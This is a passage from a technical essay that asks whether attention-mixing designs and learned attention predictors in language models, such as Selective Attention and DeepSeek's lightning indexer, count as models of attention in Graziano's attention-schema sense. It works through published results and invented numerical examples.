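The target criterion is harder to meet. Even a gate that perfectly forecast the head's usefulness would indicate at most how much the head's attention was going to matter, not where the head would attend. If a text contains "dog" twice and either occurrence would help equally, the gate could have the same value whichever one the head was about to attend to.

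Gates only partly meet the control criterion. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) points out that an output gate filters what attention has retrieved and doesn't directly change the attention weights. Editing a gate can redirect later heads, but only by changing what they read from the residual stream. The fall in first-token attention from 46.7% to 4.8% came from training the model with gates, so it doesn't show that a gate redirects its own head while the model runs.

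A gate meets the criterion of possible error better than a sink does, because it can be open when its head finds no match for the query, or shut when the match is strong. Whether this is an error about attention depends on what the gate acquired the function of indicating during training. If it learned to respond to repeated words, then staying open at the second "Ada" after the researcher's intervention would be correct about the text. It would be an error about attention only if the gate had learned to open because the head was going to find a match.

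## What changes when heads can read each other's attention scores?

The controls described so far, including learned gates, respond to vectors in the residual stream. These vectors contain the results of earlier attention but not the attention scores. The heads in a standard layer run in parallel, and none of them receives another's scores. Several designs let heads read each other's scores, so the control of attention can depend on the scores as well as the results. This does not settle the target criterion, because a network can use its scores without having a model of them.

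### Mixing scores within a layer

Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Talking-Heads Attention*, mixed attention across heads twice. For a given pair of positions, let s_g be the score from head g. The layer replaces the score of each head h with

s′ₕ = Σ_g P_gh s_g

where P is a learned matrix that stays the same for every text. After the softmax, a second learned matrix mixes the attention weights in the same way.

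Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model needs to find the one sentence that mentions both a dog and a cat. There are three earlier sentences, and the full stop ending each one carries information about that sentence. The first sentence mentions only a dog, the second only a cat, and the third both. A head that responds to dogs gives the three full stops scores of 2, 0 and 2, and a head that responds to cats gives them 0, 2 and 2. Alone, the dog head can't separate the first sentence from the third, and gives each a weight of 0.47. Adding the two heads' scores before the softmax gives 2, 2 and 4, and the weights become 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79. Averaging the two heads' weights after the softmax is less selective and gives 0.27, 0.27 and 0.47.

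Shazeer and colleagues tested the design in T5, a model with a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder, which they trained to fill in missing stretches of web text from the C4 dataset. The last column of the table is accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another:

| Heads | Size of each head | Mixing | Time per step | Log perplexity | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 32 | No | 0.17 s | 1.669 | 86.4% |
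| 24 | 32 | Yes | 0.22 s | 1.624 | 87.4% |
| 24 | 64 | No | 0.22 s | 1.625 | 86.6% |

The first two rows show a clear gain from mixing. But the third model, which has larger heads and no mixing, takes the same time per step as the mixing model and predicts missing text equally well. The mixing model uses half as many attention parameters and does slightly better on MNLI.

The researchers also plotted the mixing matrices of a 12-layer BERT model. The diagonal values, which measure how much each head keeps of its own scores, were no larger than the rest. The heads therefore exchanged information heavily, and no query-key pair was tied to a particular value vector any more. The plots don't show what the exchanges were for.

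### The same computation without any reading

Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, prove that fixed mixing is equivalent to giving each head larger matrices. For two heads with queries q₁ and q₂ and keys k₁ and k₂, the mixed score is

c₁(q₁·k₁) + c₂(q₂·k₂) = (c₁q₁, c₂q₂)·(k₁, k₂)

The right-hand side is the score of a single head whose query and key are twice as long. For instance, the dog head and the cat head amount to one head that attends to both animals. Mixing after the softmax is similarly equivalent to leaving each attention pattern unchanged and giving the head a larger OV circuit.

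So the same network can be written with or without one head reading another's scores, and the reading alone can't amount to a model of attention. Any mechanism, including a brain's attention schema, could be rewritten as one large function. But unlike talking-heads attention, a schema has a state that can differ from the attention it describes, and rewriting the schema would hide that state.

### Mixing that depends on the text

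Xiao and colleagues went on to let the mixture vary. If a is the list of all heads' scores for positions i and j, their layer computes

a′ = aW + aUᵢVᵢ + a⊗gᵢ + aUⱼVⱼ + a⊗gⱼ

where ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. W is a fixed matrix, which the researchers replaced in practice with the unmixed scores. The network computes U, V and g afresh from the vectors at the two positions. U and V pass the scores through a bottleneck of just two numbers, so each position can contribute only a simple pattern of sharing, and g turns individual heads up or down. The layer does this before the softmax and again after it. No wider head is equivalent to this version.

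In a 405-million-parameter model trained on the Pile, fixed mixing of attention scores between heads lowered perplexity from 11.68 to 11.17, and mixing that depends on the text lowered it to 10.83. The researchers also trained larger models on 300 billion tokens, including a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia that reached a perplexity of 5.95, compared with 6.29 for the original Pythia of that size and 6.01 for the original with 12 billion parameters. The larger models also normalised their queries and keys and used a short attention window in every other layer, so mixing may not explain the whole difference. Based on smaller models, the researchers estimate that an ordinary transformer needs 1.7 to 2 times as much computation to match theirs. In a speed test at 6.9 billion parameters, training ran at 83% of the ordinary speed, so the gain seems to be worth the slowdown.

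In one case study of this mixing, the model is told that Michelle has a burger, Helen has a papaya and Carol has a cannon, and must complete "Michelle owns a kind of …" with "food". In layer 16, head 11 can turn an object into its category, but on its own it attended mainly to "cannon". Heads 2 and 17 attended to "burger", and mixing their weights into head 11's moved its strongest attention from "cannon" to "burger". Head 2 tends to copy words, which would have given the wrong answer here, and the gate at "of" reduced its contribution.

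The layer computes U, V and g from the token vectors, not from the scores, so it isn't responding to head 11's mistake, although it appears to correct it. It would have borrowed from heads 2 and 17 even if head 11 had already been attending to "burger". In this respect the mixing rule resembles a gate, which also operates on attention without responding to the scores.

### Passing scores to the next layer

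*RealFormer* (2020) passes scores forward through the layers. Each head adds the scores of the corresponding head in the previous layer to its own:

S_l = QKᵀ/√d + S_(l−1)

The softmax therefore acts on a running total. Suppose a head in one layer gives three tokens scores of 0, 2 and 1, and the connected head in the next layer gives them 1, 0 and 1. The second head then applies the softmax to the sums, which are 1, 2 and 2. This changes its weights from 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 to 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42, so the second token goes from the lowest weight to a tie for the highest. *Evolving Attention with Residual Convolutions* (2021) adds convolutions, which combine neighbouring entries, to this kind of link.

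Unlike the mixing within a layer, this link creates a record of attention that is separate from the attention itself. An experimenter could alter the scores on their way to the next layer without changing where the earlier head attended, and the next layer would then use a false record. The record also distinguishes two occurrences of "dog" with identical value vectors, since each has its own score. However, it is as large as the scores it records and doesn't predict anything. It only biases each layer towards attending to the same positions as the previous one.

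### A penalty that builds up

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2024), in *Selective Attention Improves Transformer*, developed the design that comes closest to a record of past attention. It lets one token reduce the attention that all later tokens pay to another. In an ordinary layer this is impossible, because each position sets its own weights independently. The design works as follows:

1. The layer computes every head's scores as usual.
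2. It copies the scores of one head, the selecting head, which also keeps its normal job. In the copy, it sets three kinds of score to zero: negative scores, scores for the first token and each token's score for itself.
3. For each earlier token, it adds up the remaining scores from all positions before the current one. The total is that token's penalty.
4. It subtracts the penalties from the scores of every head in the layer and then applies the softmax.

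As a formula, this is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d − F)V, with F_ij = Σ_(k<i) S_kj

where S contains the copied scores after step 2 and F contains the penalties.

Suppose a text sets x to 1, then to 3, and then asks for x. To keep the example short, we count each assignment as one token. At "x=3", the selecting head gives the start token a score of 2, "x=1" a score of 4 and "x=3" itself a score of 1. Only the 4 survives step 2, so "x=1" has a penalty of 4 by the time the model reaches "x=?". The table shows the effect on another head, which at first can't tell the two assignments apart:

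| At "x=?" | Start | x=1 | x=3 | x=? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight without penalty | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Penalty | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Score after penalty | 0 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight after penalty | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

If the selecting head gives "x=1" another positive score at "x=?", say 1, the penalty rises to 5 for the next token. Penalties never fall. Leviathan and colleagues tried allowing negative values, which would also have let tokens raise later attention, but training failed to converge.

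The design adds no parameters and almost no computation, so an ordinary transformer of the same size is a fair baseline. The researchers trained models with up to 1.1 billion parameters on C4. At 98 million parameters, perplexity fell from 14.6 to 14.0, and ordinary models needed about twice as many heads to match the modified ones. On a task like the one in the table, small models of both kinds eventually reached 100% accuracy. When a new test set used only two possible values instead of 1,000, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 70%, while the modified model's stayed at 100%.

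The penalties often fall on tokens the model no longer needs. When it reads "Barack Obama", which is three tokens long, the later tokens penalise the earlier ones, whose meaning was still ambiguous. When it copies a string, it penalises each element after copying it.

### What is the penalty about?

This last behaviour closely matches the earlier example of a state that keeps heads from returning to a passage they have already covered. Leviathan and colleagues reused an attention head for a similar reason. A token is often no longer needed once another token has attended to it and absorbed its content. On this reading, the penalty is a record of what the selecting head has attended to.

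The paper's own comparison counts against the idea that the penalty works because it records attention. In one version, the penalties were computed with separate matrices that weren't used for attention. Log perplexity rose from 2.90 to 2.91 in the smaller model tested and stayed at 2.63 in the larger one. If recording attention were what helped, cutting the penalty's connection to a head should have done more harm. It seems to matter only that the penalty falls on tokens that later positions don't need.

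Even in the standard version, the penalty is an imperfect record of attention because it adds up raw scores, before any penalties and before the softmax. A token that already has a large penalty may receive almost no weight from the selecting head, but if its raw score is positive, the penalty still grows as if the head had attended to it. That growth would be a mistake if the penalty represents attention, but it could be correct if the penalty marks the token as unneeded.

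The penalty might also be a forecast, since it is in place before later tokens attend. The penalties are a good guide to which tokens the model can do without. Leviathan and colleagues found that when they discarded the tokens with the highest penalties, the model could predict as well as an ordinary transformer with only an eighth of the attention memory on texts of 2,048 tokens. An extra training term that rewarded larger penalties reduced this to 1/47.

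But a penalty also lowers the attention that a token receives, so it partly causes the outcome it predicts. A researcher could separate the two effects by looking at later heads' scores before the subtraction. If those scores are already low for penalised tokens, the penalty predicts what the heads would have done anyway. If they are high, as in the table above, the penalty overrides the heads.

### Combining neighbouring scores

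Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, let a head combine the scores of neighbouring pairs of tokens. Each new score is a weighted sum over the current query and the five before it, and over 11 neighbouring keys:

s′_ij = Σ_a Σ_b θ_ab s_(i−a, j−b)

Each head has its own learned weights θ. A head can use them to find a passage that mentions both "Alice" and "rabbit", even though no single token matches both. The design also mixes the attention weights of pairs of heads after the softmax.

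The models had 880 million parameters and were trained on 105 billion tokens of the SlimPajama dataset. The modification lowered perplexity from 11.25 to 11.09 and raised the average score on nine benchmarks from 43.7% to 44.4%. The gains were much larger when the model had to retrieve facts hidden in a long text. After further training on longer texts, the standard model found 41.1% of the facts when four were hidden, and the modified model found 77.7%. A version of the modified model without an extra normalisation step found 96.3%.

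The number of parameters hardly changed, but training slowed from 54,300 to 11,500 tokens per second and used more than three times as much memory. Golovneva and colleagues attribute this mainly to their unoptimised code. Even so, the standard model could have trained on almost five times as much text in the same time, so the two models weren't compared using equal computing resources.

Many of the learned weights left the scores nearly unchanged, but some had a recognisable function. One head attended more strongly where a sequence of recent tokens matched an earlier one. Another gave a token more attention if the preceding positions had scored it highly, which is the reverse of Selective Attention's penalty. Pairs of heads often learned to subtract one head's weights from the other's.

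The head that favours recently attended tokens computes its new score as a plain weighted sum, so Xiao and colleagues' argument applies again. A head with longer queries and keys could compute the same scores directly from the neighbouring tokens' vectors, except where the causal mask cuts off later keys. Apart from that exception, the head doesn't need a short memory of its own attention to favour those tokens. Golovneva and colleagues make the same point about mixing pairs of heads, which they show is equivalent to ordinary attention with larger matrices.

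### Newer designs mix something else

Mixing scores doesn't seem to have become standard. In *Interleaved Head Attention*, Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) still describe the core of modern language models as multi-head attention in which heads don't communicate. One obstacle is FlashAttention, widely used software that saves time and memory by never storing the full table of scores. According to *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025), talking-heads attention is incompatible with it, and Golovneva and colleagues report a similar problem with their design. Output gates, which don't need access to the scores, have spread much further.

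The newer designs avoid the problem by letting heads interact before they compute any scores, so no head reads where another attends. *Knocking-Heads Attention* adds small modules that share features between heads. Duvvuri and colleagues build new queries, keys and values by combining those of all the heads. This allows matches that score mixing can't produce, such as between head 1's query and head 2's key. They report gains of 10–20% on finding one item among similar distractors in texts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens and, after fine-tuning for reasoning, 5.8% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

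*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a different idea, "Bayes-softmax", in a simplified theoretical model. Bayes-softmax normalises each head by the output of all the heads, so a head's weights depend partly on how strongly the others respond. This is closer than ordinary softmax to the system-wide competition in Graziano's theory. But in that theory the competition is attention itself and the schema is a model of it, so Bayes-softmax would change attention without adding a schema.

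### Using scores and modelling them

The main objection to these designs is that most of them use attention scores only to compute new scores and never form a separate state that describes attention. The size of the scores is a less serious objection, because compactness is the easiest criterion to relax.

| | Target | Compactness | Prediction | Control | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
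| Talking-heads attention | Only in one way of writing the arithmetic | No | No | Yes | No |
| Dynamic mixing | Scores are an input but don't determine the mixture | No | No | Yes | No |
| *RealFormer* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Possible in principle; not tested |
| Selective Attention | Partly: raw scores of one head | Partly | Unclear: penalties also cause low attention | Yes | Possible in principle; not tested |
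| Multi-Token Attention | Only in one way of writing the arithmetic | No | No | Yes | No |

Selective Attention does best on compactness. After 1,000 tokens, the selecting head has produced about 500,000 scores, which the layer summarises in 1,000 penalties that apply to every head. The summary leaves out which positions contributed to each penalty and when. But it still has one number for every token in the text, which makes it much more detailed than the schema Graziano describes.

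A further experiment could test whether a record of actual attention helps such a model. The layer would build the penalties from the selecting head's final attention weights instead of its raw scores, so a token's penalty would grow only when the head attended to it. Training would be slow because each position's weights would depend on the penalties from earlier positions. If the model predicted text better than one whose penalties came from separate matrices, that would be evidence that a record of where one head has attended helps determine where the others should attend.

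## Are learned predictors of attention scores models of attention?

A design that lets heads read each other's attention scores must calculate those scores first, which takes a lot of compute when a text has hundreds of thousands of tokens. Some language models therefore contain a small, fast component that predicts which tokens the heads will need, and the heads calculate scores only for those tokens. This component is the best candidate so far for a model of attention in a working language model, because it predicts attention, helps control it, and its predictions can be wrong.

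### Why guess where attention will go?

With full attention, a model compares each new query with the key of every earlier token, so each new token takes more computation than the last. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. After a million tokens, the model loads 15 GB of cached keys and values for every token it generates, about as much data as the parameters it uses for that token. Most of this work contributes little to the output, because heads concentrate their attention weight on a small fraction of the text.

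A system can reduce computation by evicting keys and values from the cache, which frees memory but is permanent, or by keeping them all and reading only a few for each query. Either way, it has to predict which tokens will matter.

The simplest rules do not depend on the content of the text. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, describes an experiment in which half the layers of a smaller model could attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. The model was not retrained, and its score on the long-context test RULER fell from 75.28 to 6.51 at 128,000 tokens.

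Other rules rely on past attention. H2O (2023) keeps the most recent tokens and those that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV (2024) keeps the tokens that the last part of the prompt attends to, selecting them separately for each head. Both methods use real attention weights, but they assume that future attention will resemble past attention. If a contract mentions a fee once on page 3 and no head attends to it again, H2O may evict those tokens before the user asks about the fee. Ho and colleagues note that such rules do not reliably predict which tokens later queries will need.

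Several newer methods predict attention in advance. SeerAttention (2024) trains a small gate to predict which blocks of text will receive attention, using condensed queries and keys. TokenButler (2025) trains a small network to estimate, early in the forward pass, how important each token will be to heads in later layers. AttentionPredictor (2025) trains a convolutional network to predict the next attention pattern from the preceding ones.

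Expected Attention (2025) calculates its forecast without training a predictor. If a head's future queries follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, the average exponential of the score for a key k is

exp(μ·k/√d + kᵀΣk/(2d))

A key therefore ranks highly if it matches the average query, or if the queries vary a lot along its direction, because then a few of them will match it strongly.

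### The lightning indexer

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a forecaster into one of its main models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company took an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, and added a "lightning indexer" to its attention layers. For the current token t and an earlier token s, the indexer computes

I_ts = Σⱼ w_tj ReLU(q_tj·k_s)

The sum runs over several small indexer heads. Their queries q and weights w are computed from the current token's vector. The heads share a single key k, computed from the earlier token's vector. ReLU replaces negative dot products with zero. The layer selects the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, and its ordinary heads attend only to those. The index scores are used only for this selection and don't enter the attention weights.

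DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages:

1. In a short warm-up, the model kept full attention and only the indexer learned. At each position, the researchers added up the attention weights of all the ordinary heads and rescaled the totals to sum to one. The indexer learned to match this target, p. Its loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and the softmax of the index scores, Σₜ D(pₜ ‖ softmax(Iₜ)). This stage used 2.1 billion tokens.
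2. The ordinary heads then switched to the selected tokens, and the whole model trained on another 943.7 billion tokens. The indexer kept the same kind of loss, but only over the selected tokens.

Throughout training, the indexer learned only from the mismatch between its scores and the model's attention, while the rest of the model learned only from predicting the next token. Training therefore never directly rewarded the indexer for improving the model's answers.

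### Dropping the token that holds the answer

Suppose a text says that Ada's train leaves at 9:40 on a sunny day, and the user asks for the time. To keep the example small, the layer has four ordinary heads, four tokens to choose from and room for two. The indexer has two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5, and all the numbers are invented:

| Token | Dot product, indexer head 1 | Dot product, indexer head 2 | Index score | Softmax of index scores | Average weight under full attention |
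|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| train | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 9:40 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 1.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| sunny | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The forecast in the fifth column is almost perfect, and the layer selects "Ada" and "train". Three of the ordinary heads would have given these two tokens 90% of their weight, so they lose little. But the fourth head would have given 0.85 to "9:40" and 0.05 to each of the other tokens. With "9:40" excluded, it divides its weight equally between "Ada" and "train", and the layer loses the answer. This can happen because the indexer forecasts the heads' combined attention, so a token that would get moderate weight from several heads can displace one that would get most of a single head's weight.

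A bad forecast can also make the layer leave out a token that a head needs. If the indexer had scored "9:40" at 0, the layer would still have selected the other two tokens. The second stage of training would not penalise this mistake, because its loss covers only selected tokens and is the same whether "9:40" scores 1.6 or 0. The indexer could learn to score such a token better only indirectly, from its mistakes on other tokens. With 2,048 places instead of two, the layer has much more room for tokens that only one head needs, but it still leaves out more than 98% of a 128,000-token text.

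### How accurate is the forecast?

*A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges of Native Top-k Sparse Attention* (Xiu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested the indexer in V3.2-Exp, an earlier release with the same architecture. The study compared the tokens the indexer selected with those the ordinary heads would have scored highest, using texts of about 128,000 tokens from the HELMET benchmark, with ten samples per dataset. On average, about 60% of the tokens overlapped, compared with less than 2% expected from a random selection.

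There are three reasons to think the forecast is better than the 60% figure indicates. First, the figure counts tokens, not attention weight, so the missed tokens may be ones that would have received very little. Second, different heads attend to different tokens, so no single selection can match them all. Third, the heads' scores for unselected tokens had no effect on the model's output during the second stage of training. Nothing kept those scores meaningful, so some of the tokens that the heads "would have" attended to may have scored highly only by chance.

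A partly correct selection of tokens can be enough. Xiu and colleagues also gave each head in a version of Llama 3 8B exactly 2,048 tokens and varied how many of them were correct. Performance on the benchmark improved as the proportion of correct tokens rose, then levelled off.

Task scores suggest that the indexer reduces performance little, if at all. According to the *DeepSeek-V3.2* report, V3.2-Exp performed about as well as V3.1-Terminus overall and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent long-context test. However, V3.2-Exp also received far more training on long texts than V3.1-Terminus, which could have hidden any drop in performance caused by the indexer.

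The *GLM-5* report gives a closer comparison, because GLM-5 needed only about 20 billion tokens of sparse-attention training. At 128,000 tokens, the version with an indexer scored higher than the full-attention version on SQuAD (86.0 against 79.7) but lower on HotpotQA (63.0 against 66.3). HotpotQA questions may be harder for the indexer because they require facts from more than one document, but a difference of about three points on one test is weak evidence.

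The same developers added an indexer to a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and tested it on RULER before and after the rest of the model had adapted:

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 92.96 | 79.21 |
| Indexer added, rest of the model frozen | 90.09 | 71.35 |
| Indexer and model trained together | 93.45 | 78.86 |

The paper describes the method as "lossless by construction", which can't be right, because a layer that reads a limited selection loses whatever the indexer missed. The frozen model lost almost eight points at the longer length.

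Training the two together closed most of the gap, but the table doesn't show whether the indexer's forecasts improved or the heads adapted to its selections. An experiment by Xiu and colleagues suggests that the heads adapted. They fine-tuned the Llama model with attention restricted to each query's best-matching tokens, 1% of the total. The model then did better under such a restriction than one fine-tuned on the same data with full attention. They calculated the best matches exactly, without an indexer, so the improvement must have come from the rest of the model. The heads also tended to concentrate their attention on fewer tokens, which should make that attention easier to forecast.

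### Indexers in 2026

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes models that combine selection with compression. In about half the layers, the model merges every four tokens into one entry, and the indexer selects 512 or 1,024 of these entries, depending on the model's size. The layers in between merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all the entries, so they don't need an indexer. The indexer's queries and the ordinary heads' queries come from the same compressed vector. DeepSeek introduced the indexer during pretraining rather than adding it afterward. V4-Flash, the smaller version, used full attention for its first trillion tokens but trained with selection for most of its 32 trillion. It scored 44.7 on the long-context test LongBench-V2, compared with 40.2 for V3.2, but the two models differ in too many other ways for this to be evidence about the indexer.

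As texts grow longer, the indexer comes to take up most of the computing time. In *LongCat Sparse Attention*, Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed a V3.2-style layer at the Chinese company Meituan. The ordinary heads took about 0.10 milliseconds per token at any length. The indexer took 0.034 milliseconds per token at 4,000 tokens and 0.930 at a million, where it accounted for 90% of the total.

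Zan and colleagues reduced this computation by letting one layer's indexer also choose tokens for the next layer. Simply reusing the selection made the model much worse. Quality recovered when they trained the indexer to match the attention of both layers, though results were worse when more layers shared an indexer. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tests sharing across more layers in V3.2. When one layer in eight kept its own indexer, the RULER score fell by 0.7 points, within the margin of error. When only one layer in 32 did, the LongBench v2 score fell by 29.8 points. Extra training of the remaining indexers reduced that drop to 5.2 points.

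Sharing an indexer across layers makes its prediction task harder. An indexer that serves only its own layer runs just before the attention heads and starts from the same vector. A shared indexer also predicts attention in later layers, whose queries depend on output the first layer hasn't yet produced.

Other papers reduce the memory or time the forecast needs. *Self-Indexing Attention for Compression-Compatible Sparse Long-Context LLM Inference* (2026) keeps only the sign of each number in V4-Flash's stored indexer keys, which takes one bit. The model then succeeded in 228 of 480 attempts at problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 234 before, a difference small enough to be chance. *AttentionIndex* (2026) speeds up the search by approximating the indexer's choices, and measures success by how many of those choices it recovers. Since the indexer is itself a forecast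 of attention, even a perfect score would reproduce all of its misses.

### The case for a model of attention

The indexer meets the target criterion more clearly than anything ordinary training is known to have produced. It can give two occurrences of "dog" different scores, and its loss measures only how well those scores match the heads' attention. In Dretske's terms, it is hard to see what function training could have given the scores other than indicating attention.

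The index scores also avoid the problem that a query "predicts" attention only by causing it. They determine which tokens the heads can read, but not how the heads divide their attention among those tokens. A researcher can therefore test the scores as predictions by comparing them with the attention weights on the selected tokens.

The scores can be wrong in the way the error criterion requires. Suppose a researcher removes the fourth head in the train example and gives the layer room for three tokens. The indexer's input hasn't changed, so it still scores "9:40" at 1.6 and selects it, although the remaining heads hardly use it. The indexer now misrepresents the layer's attention, much as a phantom limb misrepresents the body, and the layer wastes one of its three places. The mistake is about attention rather than the text, which still contains the train's time. The partial overlap that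 Xiu and colleagues measured suggests that forecasts are also sometimes wrong in normal operation, though it can't show exactly how often.

The predictor's scores determine which tokens the heads can attend to, but not how much weight each selected token gets. In the original example, raising the score of "9:40" from 1.6 to 1.8 would select it in place of "train" and change every head's attention pattern. Raising it further, to 5, would change nothing, because each head computes its own weights over the selected tokens.

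The forecast is compact in that it gives each merged entry one score, rather than one weight per head. The larger V4 model has 128 ordinary heads, so after a million tokens, full attention over the 250,000 merged entries would produce 32 million weights at each position in each such layer. The indexer replaces these with 250,000 scores. It still scores every entry separately, so the forecast is no more schematic than the penalties in Selective Attention.

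The indexer also simplifies attention by leaving out competition. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), each key's score is independent of the other keys. If a text contained a hundred identical copies of "Ada", each copy would get a smaller share of attention than a single copy would, but its index score would be the same. A schema is supposed to leave out parts of the mechanism it describes, but competition defines attention in Graziano's theory.

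### A model, or the first stage of attention?

A sceptic could reply that the indexer is just the first stage of attention. It compares queries with keys and picks the best matches, which is roughly what a head does. On this view, V3.2 has a two-stage attention mechanism, and neither stage is a model of the other.

During the warm-up, the indexer is a model of attention. The heads attend to the whole text, and the indexer learns to predict their attention without affecting it. Once selection begins, the indexer's predictions are harder to separate from the heads' attention, because the heads see only the tokens that the indexer selects. If it predicts that a token will receive no attention and leaves it out, the heads can't attend to that token, so the prediction comes true. In V4, the heads did most of their learning under selection, so it isn't clear that they still have a "full attention"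 pattern that the indexer could predict wrongly.

Training the indexer and the model together therefore makes the indexer more important to the network but less like a description of something separate. I don't think this rules out the indexer as a model of attention, since Graziano's schema also changes the attention it models, and the indexer's loss still ties its scores to the attention weights that the heads compute.

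A more serious limitation is that the indexer represents very little about attention. *ADIndex* (2026) notes that the indexer has to score the whole preceding text independently for each query. It keeps no record of where the heads attended previously, so it can't represent how attention moves or stays in place over time. It also predicts only where attention will go, whereas Graziano's schema also predicts what effects attention will have.

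### Does it matter who added the predictor?

Some predictors are clearly separate from the model they serve. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds a second, separately trained predictor to V4-Flash. It identifies the parts of the cache that the model is likely to need and loads them into fast memory. The paper reports comparable or better results on most benchmarks with about 13.5% of the memory, and says the developers had to suspend the project before improving the design.

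If such a tool were removed, the model would work as before but need more computation. The same is true of the indexer in the frozen GLM-4.7-Flash. The heads in V3.2 and V4 have adapted to the selection, so removing the indexer might make those models' predictions worse as well as slowing them down. Testing V3.2 with selection switched off would show how much the model depends on it.

This dependence shows that a jointly trained indexer is part of the network in a way that an outside tool isn't, but it doesn't make the indexer's scores a better description of attention. An outside tool that made the same predictions would meet the same five criteria, since they concern what a state indicates and does, not where it came from. Both kinds of predictor count as models of attention if we treat a transformer and its tools as one system, but only the built-in indexer counts if we consider the network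 alone.

Neither kind is evidence that networks develop such a model on their own. Engineers chose attention as the indexer's target and wrote a loss to enforce it, much as researchers did in the schemas they built for their experiments. The indexer is still a useful test for the theory, because DeepSeek had no interest in attention schemas and arrived at a simplified, predictive model of attention purely to save computation. But Graziano argues that a model is needed to direct attention well, whereas a transformer with unlimited computing power would have no use for the indexer.

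### Who reads the forecast?

The indexer counts as a simple model of attention on the lenient reading of the theory, even if only one layer uses its forecast. Its main weakness is that the forecast gets larger as the text gets longer.

On the strict reading, the indexer does not count as a model of attention. The layer uses the index scores to make a selection and then discards them, so they never enter the residual stream. Later components can respond to what the heads retrieved, but they can't distinguish a fact that is missing from the text from one that the indexer left out. When layers share a selection, more of them use the indexer's prediction, but all for the same purpose. If a user asked the model which page it had just consulted, its answer couldn't draw on the index scores themselves.

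Ho and colleagues tested almost the reverse arrangement, in which the model writes out which parts of a text it needs to attend to. They divided long texts into numbered chunks of about 2,000 tokens and instructed the model to name the chunks it needed as it reasoned. Software then hid the other chunks from the layers that use full attention. Across 15 tasks, Gemma-4-31B attended to 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points, while Qwen-3.6-27B attended to 19.6% fewer and its accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The researchers chose these tasks because they suited the method. On six others, it reduced accuracy or made the model attend to more tokens.

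Such a declaration is available to the whole network, because it becomes part of the text that every layer processes. But it may describe the document rather than attention. If a model outputs that chunk 7 contains the year a company went public, when the year is in chunk 9, the error is about where the fact is and not about where the model will attend, because the software forces its attention to follow the declaration.

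Ho and colleagues also ran a version in which the model made the same kind of declarations but could still see every chunk. Accuracy was about two points higher than when chunks were hidden, so the models usually named enough of what they needed. Researchers could also use this version to test directly whether the declarations predict attention. They could record where the heads attend after the model names chunk 7, then redirect the heads to chunk 9 without changing the text. If the model named chunk 9 in its next declaration, it would be using some information about where its heads attend.

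## Could a model of attention be spread over many components?

Engineers built the lightning indexer as a separate module, but ordinary training doesn't particularly favor keeping a model of attention in one place. Each head or gate examined so far fails at least one of the five criteria or hasn't been shown to meet them all, but several components together might meet all five. Their shared model could occupy a few directions in the residual stream, with many heads contributing to it and many others using it, and a search for a single "schema head" would miss it. This possibility is hard to describe precisely enough for an experiment to show it to be false.

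### Heads that share their work

Many known functions don't correspond one-to-one with heads. Some heads perform several functions. For example, Luger and colleagues found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two halves of years, the pieces of long words, and successive line breaks. One function can also be spread across several heads, which researchers call attention superposition. The idea is that a network learns more ways of attending than it has heads and stores the extra ones as combinations of heads.

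The earlier example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" shows why combinations would be useful, since one head can't separate the two phrases. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that when a model has more such phrases to learn than heads, it may resort to superposition. With invented numbers, two heads can handle three phrases:

| Current word | Weight on "keep", head A | Weight on "keep", head B | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" | Added to "track" |
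|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| at | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| on | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

The two-head circuit needs both heads to complete "keep … on" with "track". Without head A it predicts "bay", and without head B it predicts "mind". Someone who studied head A alone would also struggle to explain why it attends from "on" to "keep".

The evidence that real models do this is suggestive but not conclusive. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each of its 100,000 features could move information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When the researchers limited every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error. More of its features also linked words that seemed unrelated. Some loss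 was likely in any case, because a mixture of heads is more flexible than one head. The researchers ask readers to treat these results as informally as remarks at a lab meeting.

They also found signs of sharing between layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Much of what the residual stream contains at layer 4 is still there at layer 10, and a joint autoencoder saves features by encoding it once, so the result may not mean that heads in the two layers cooperate.

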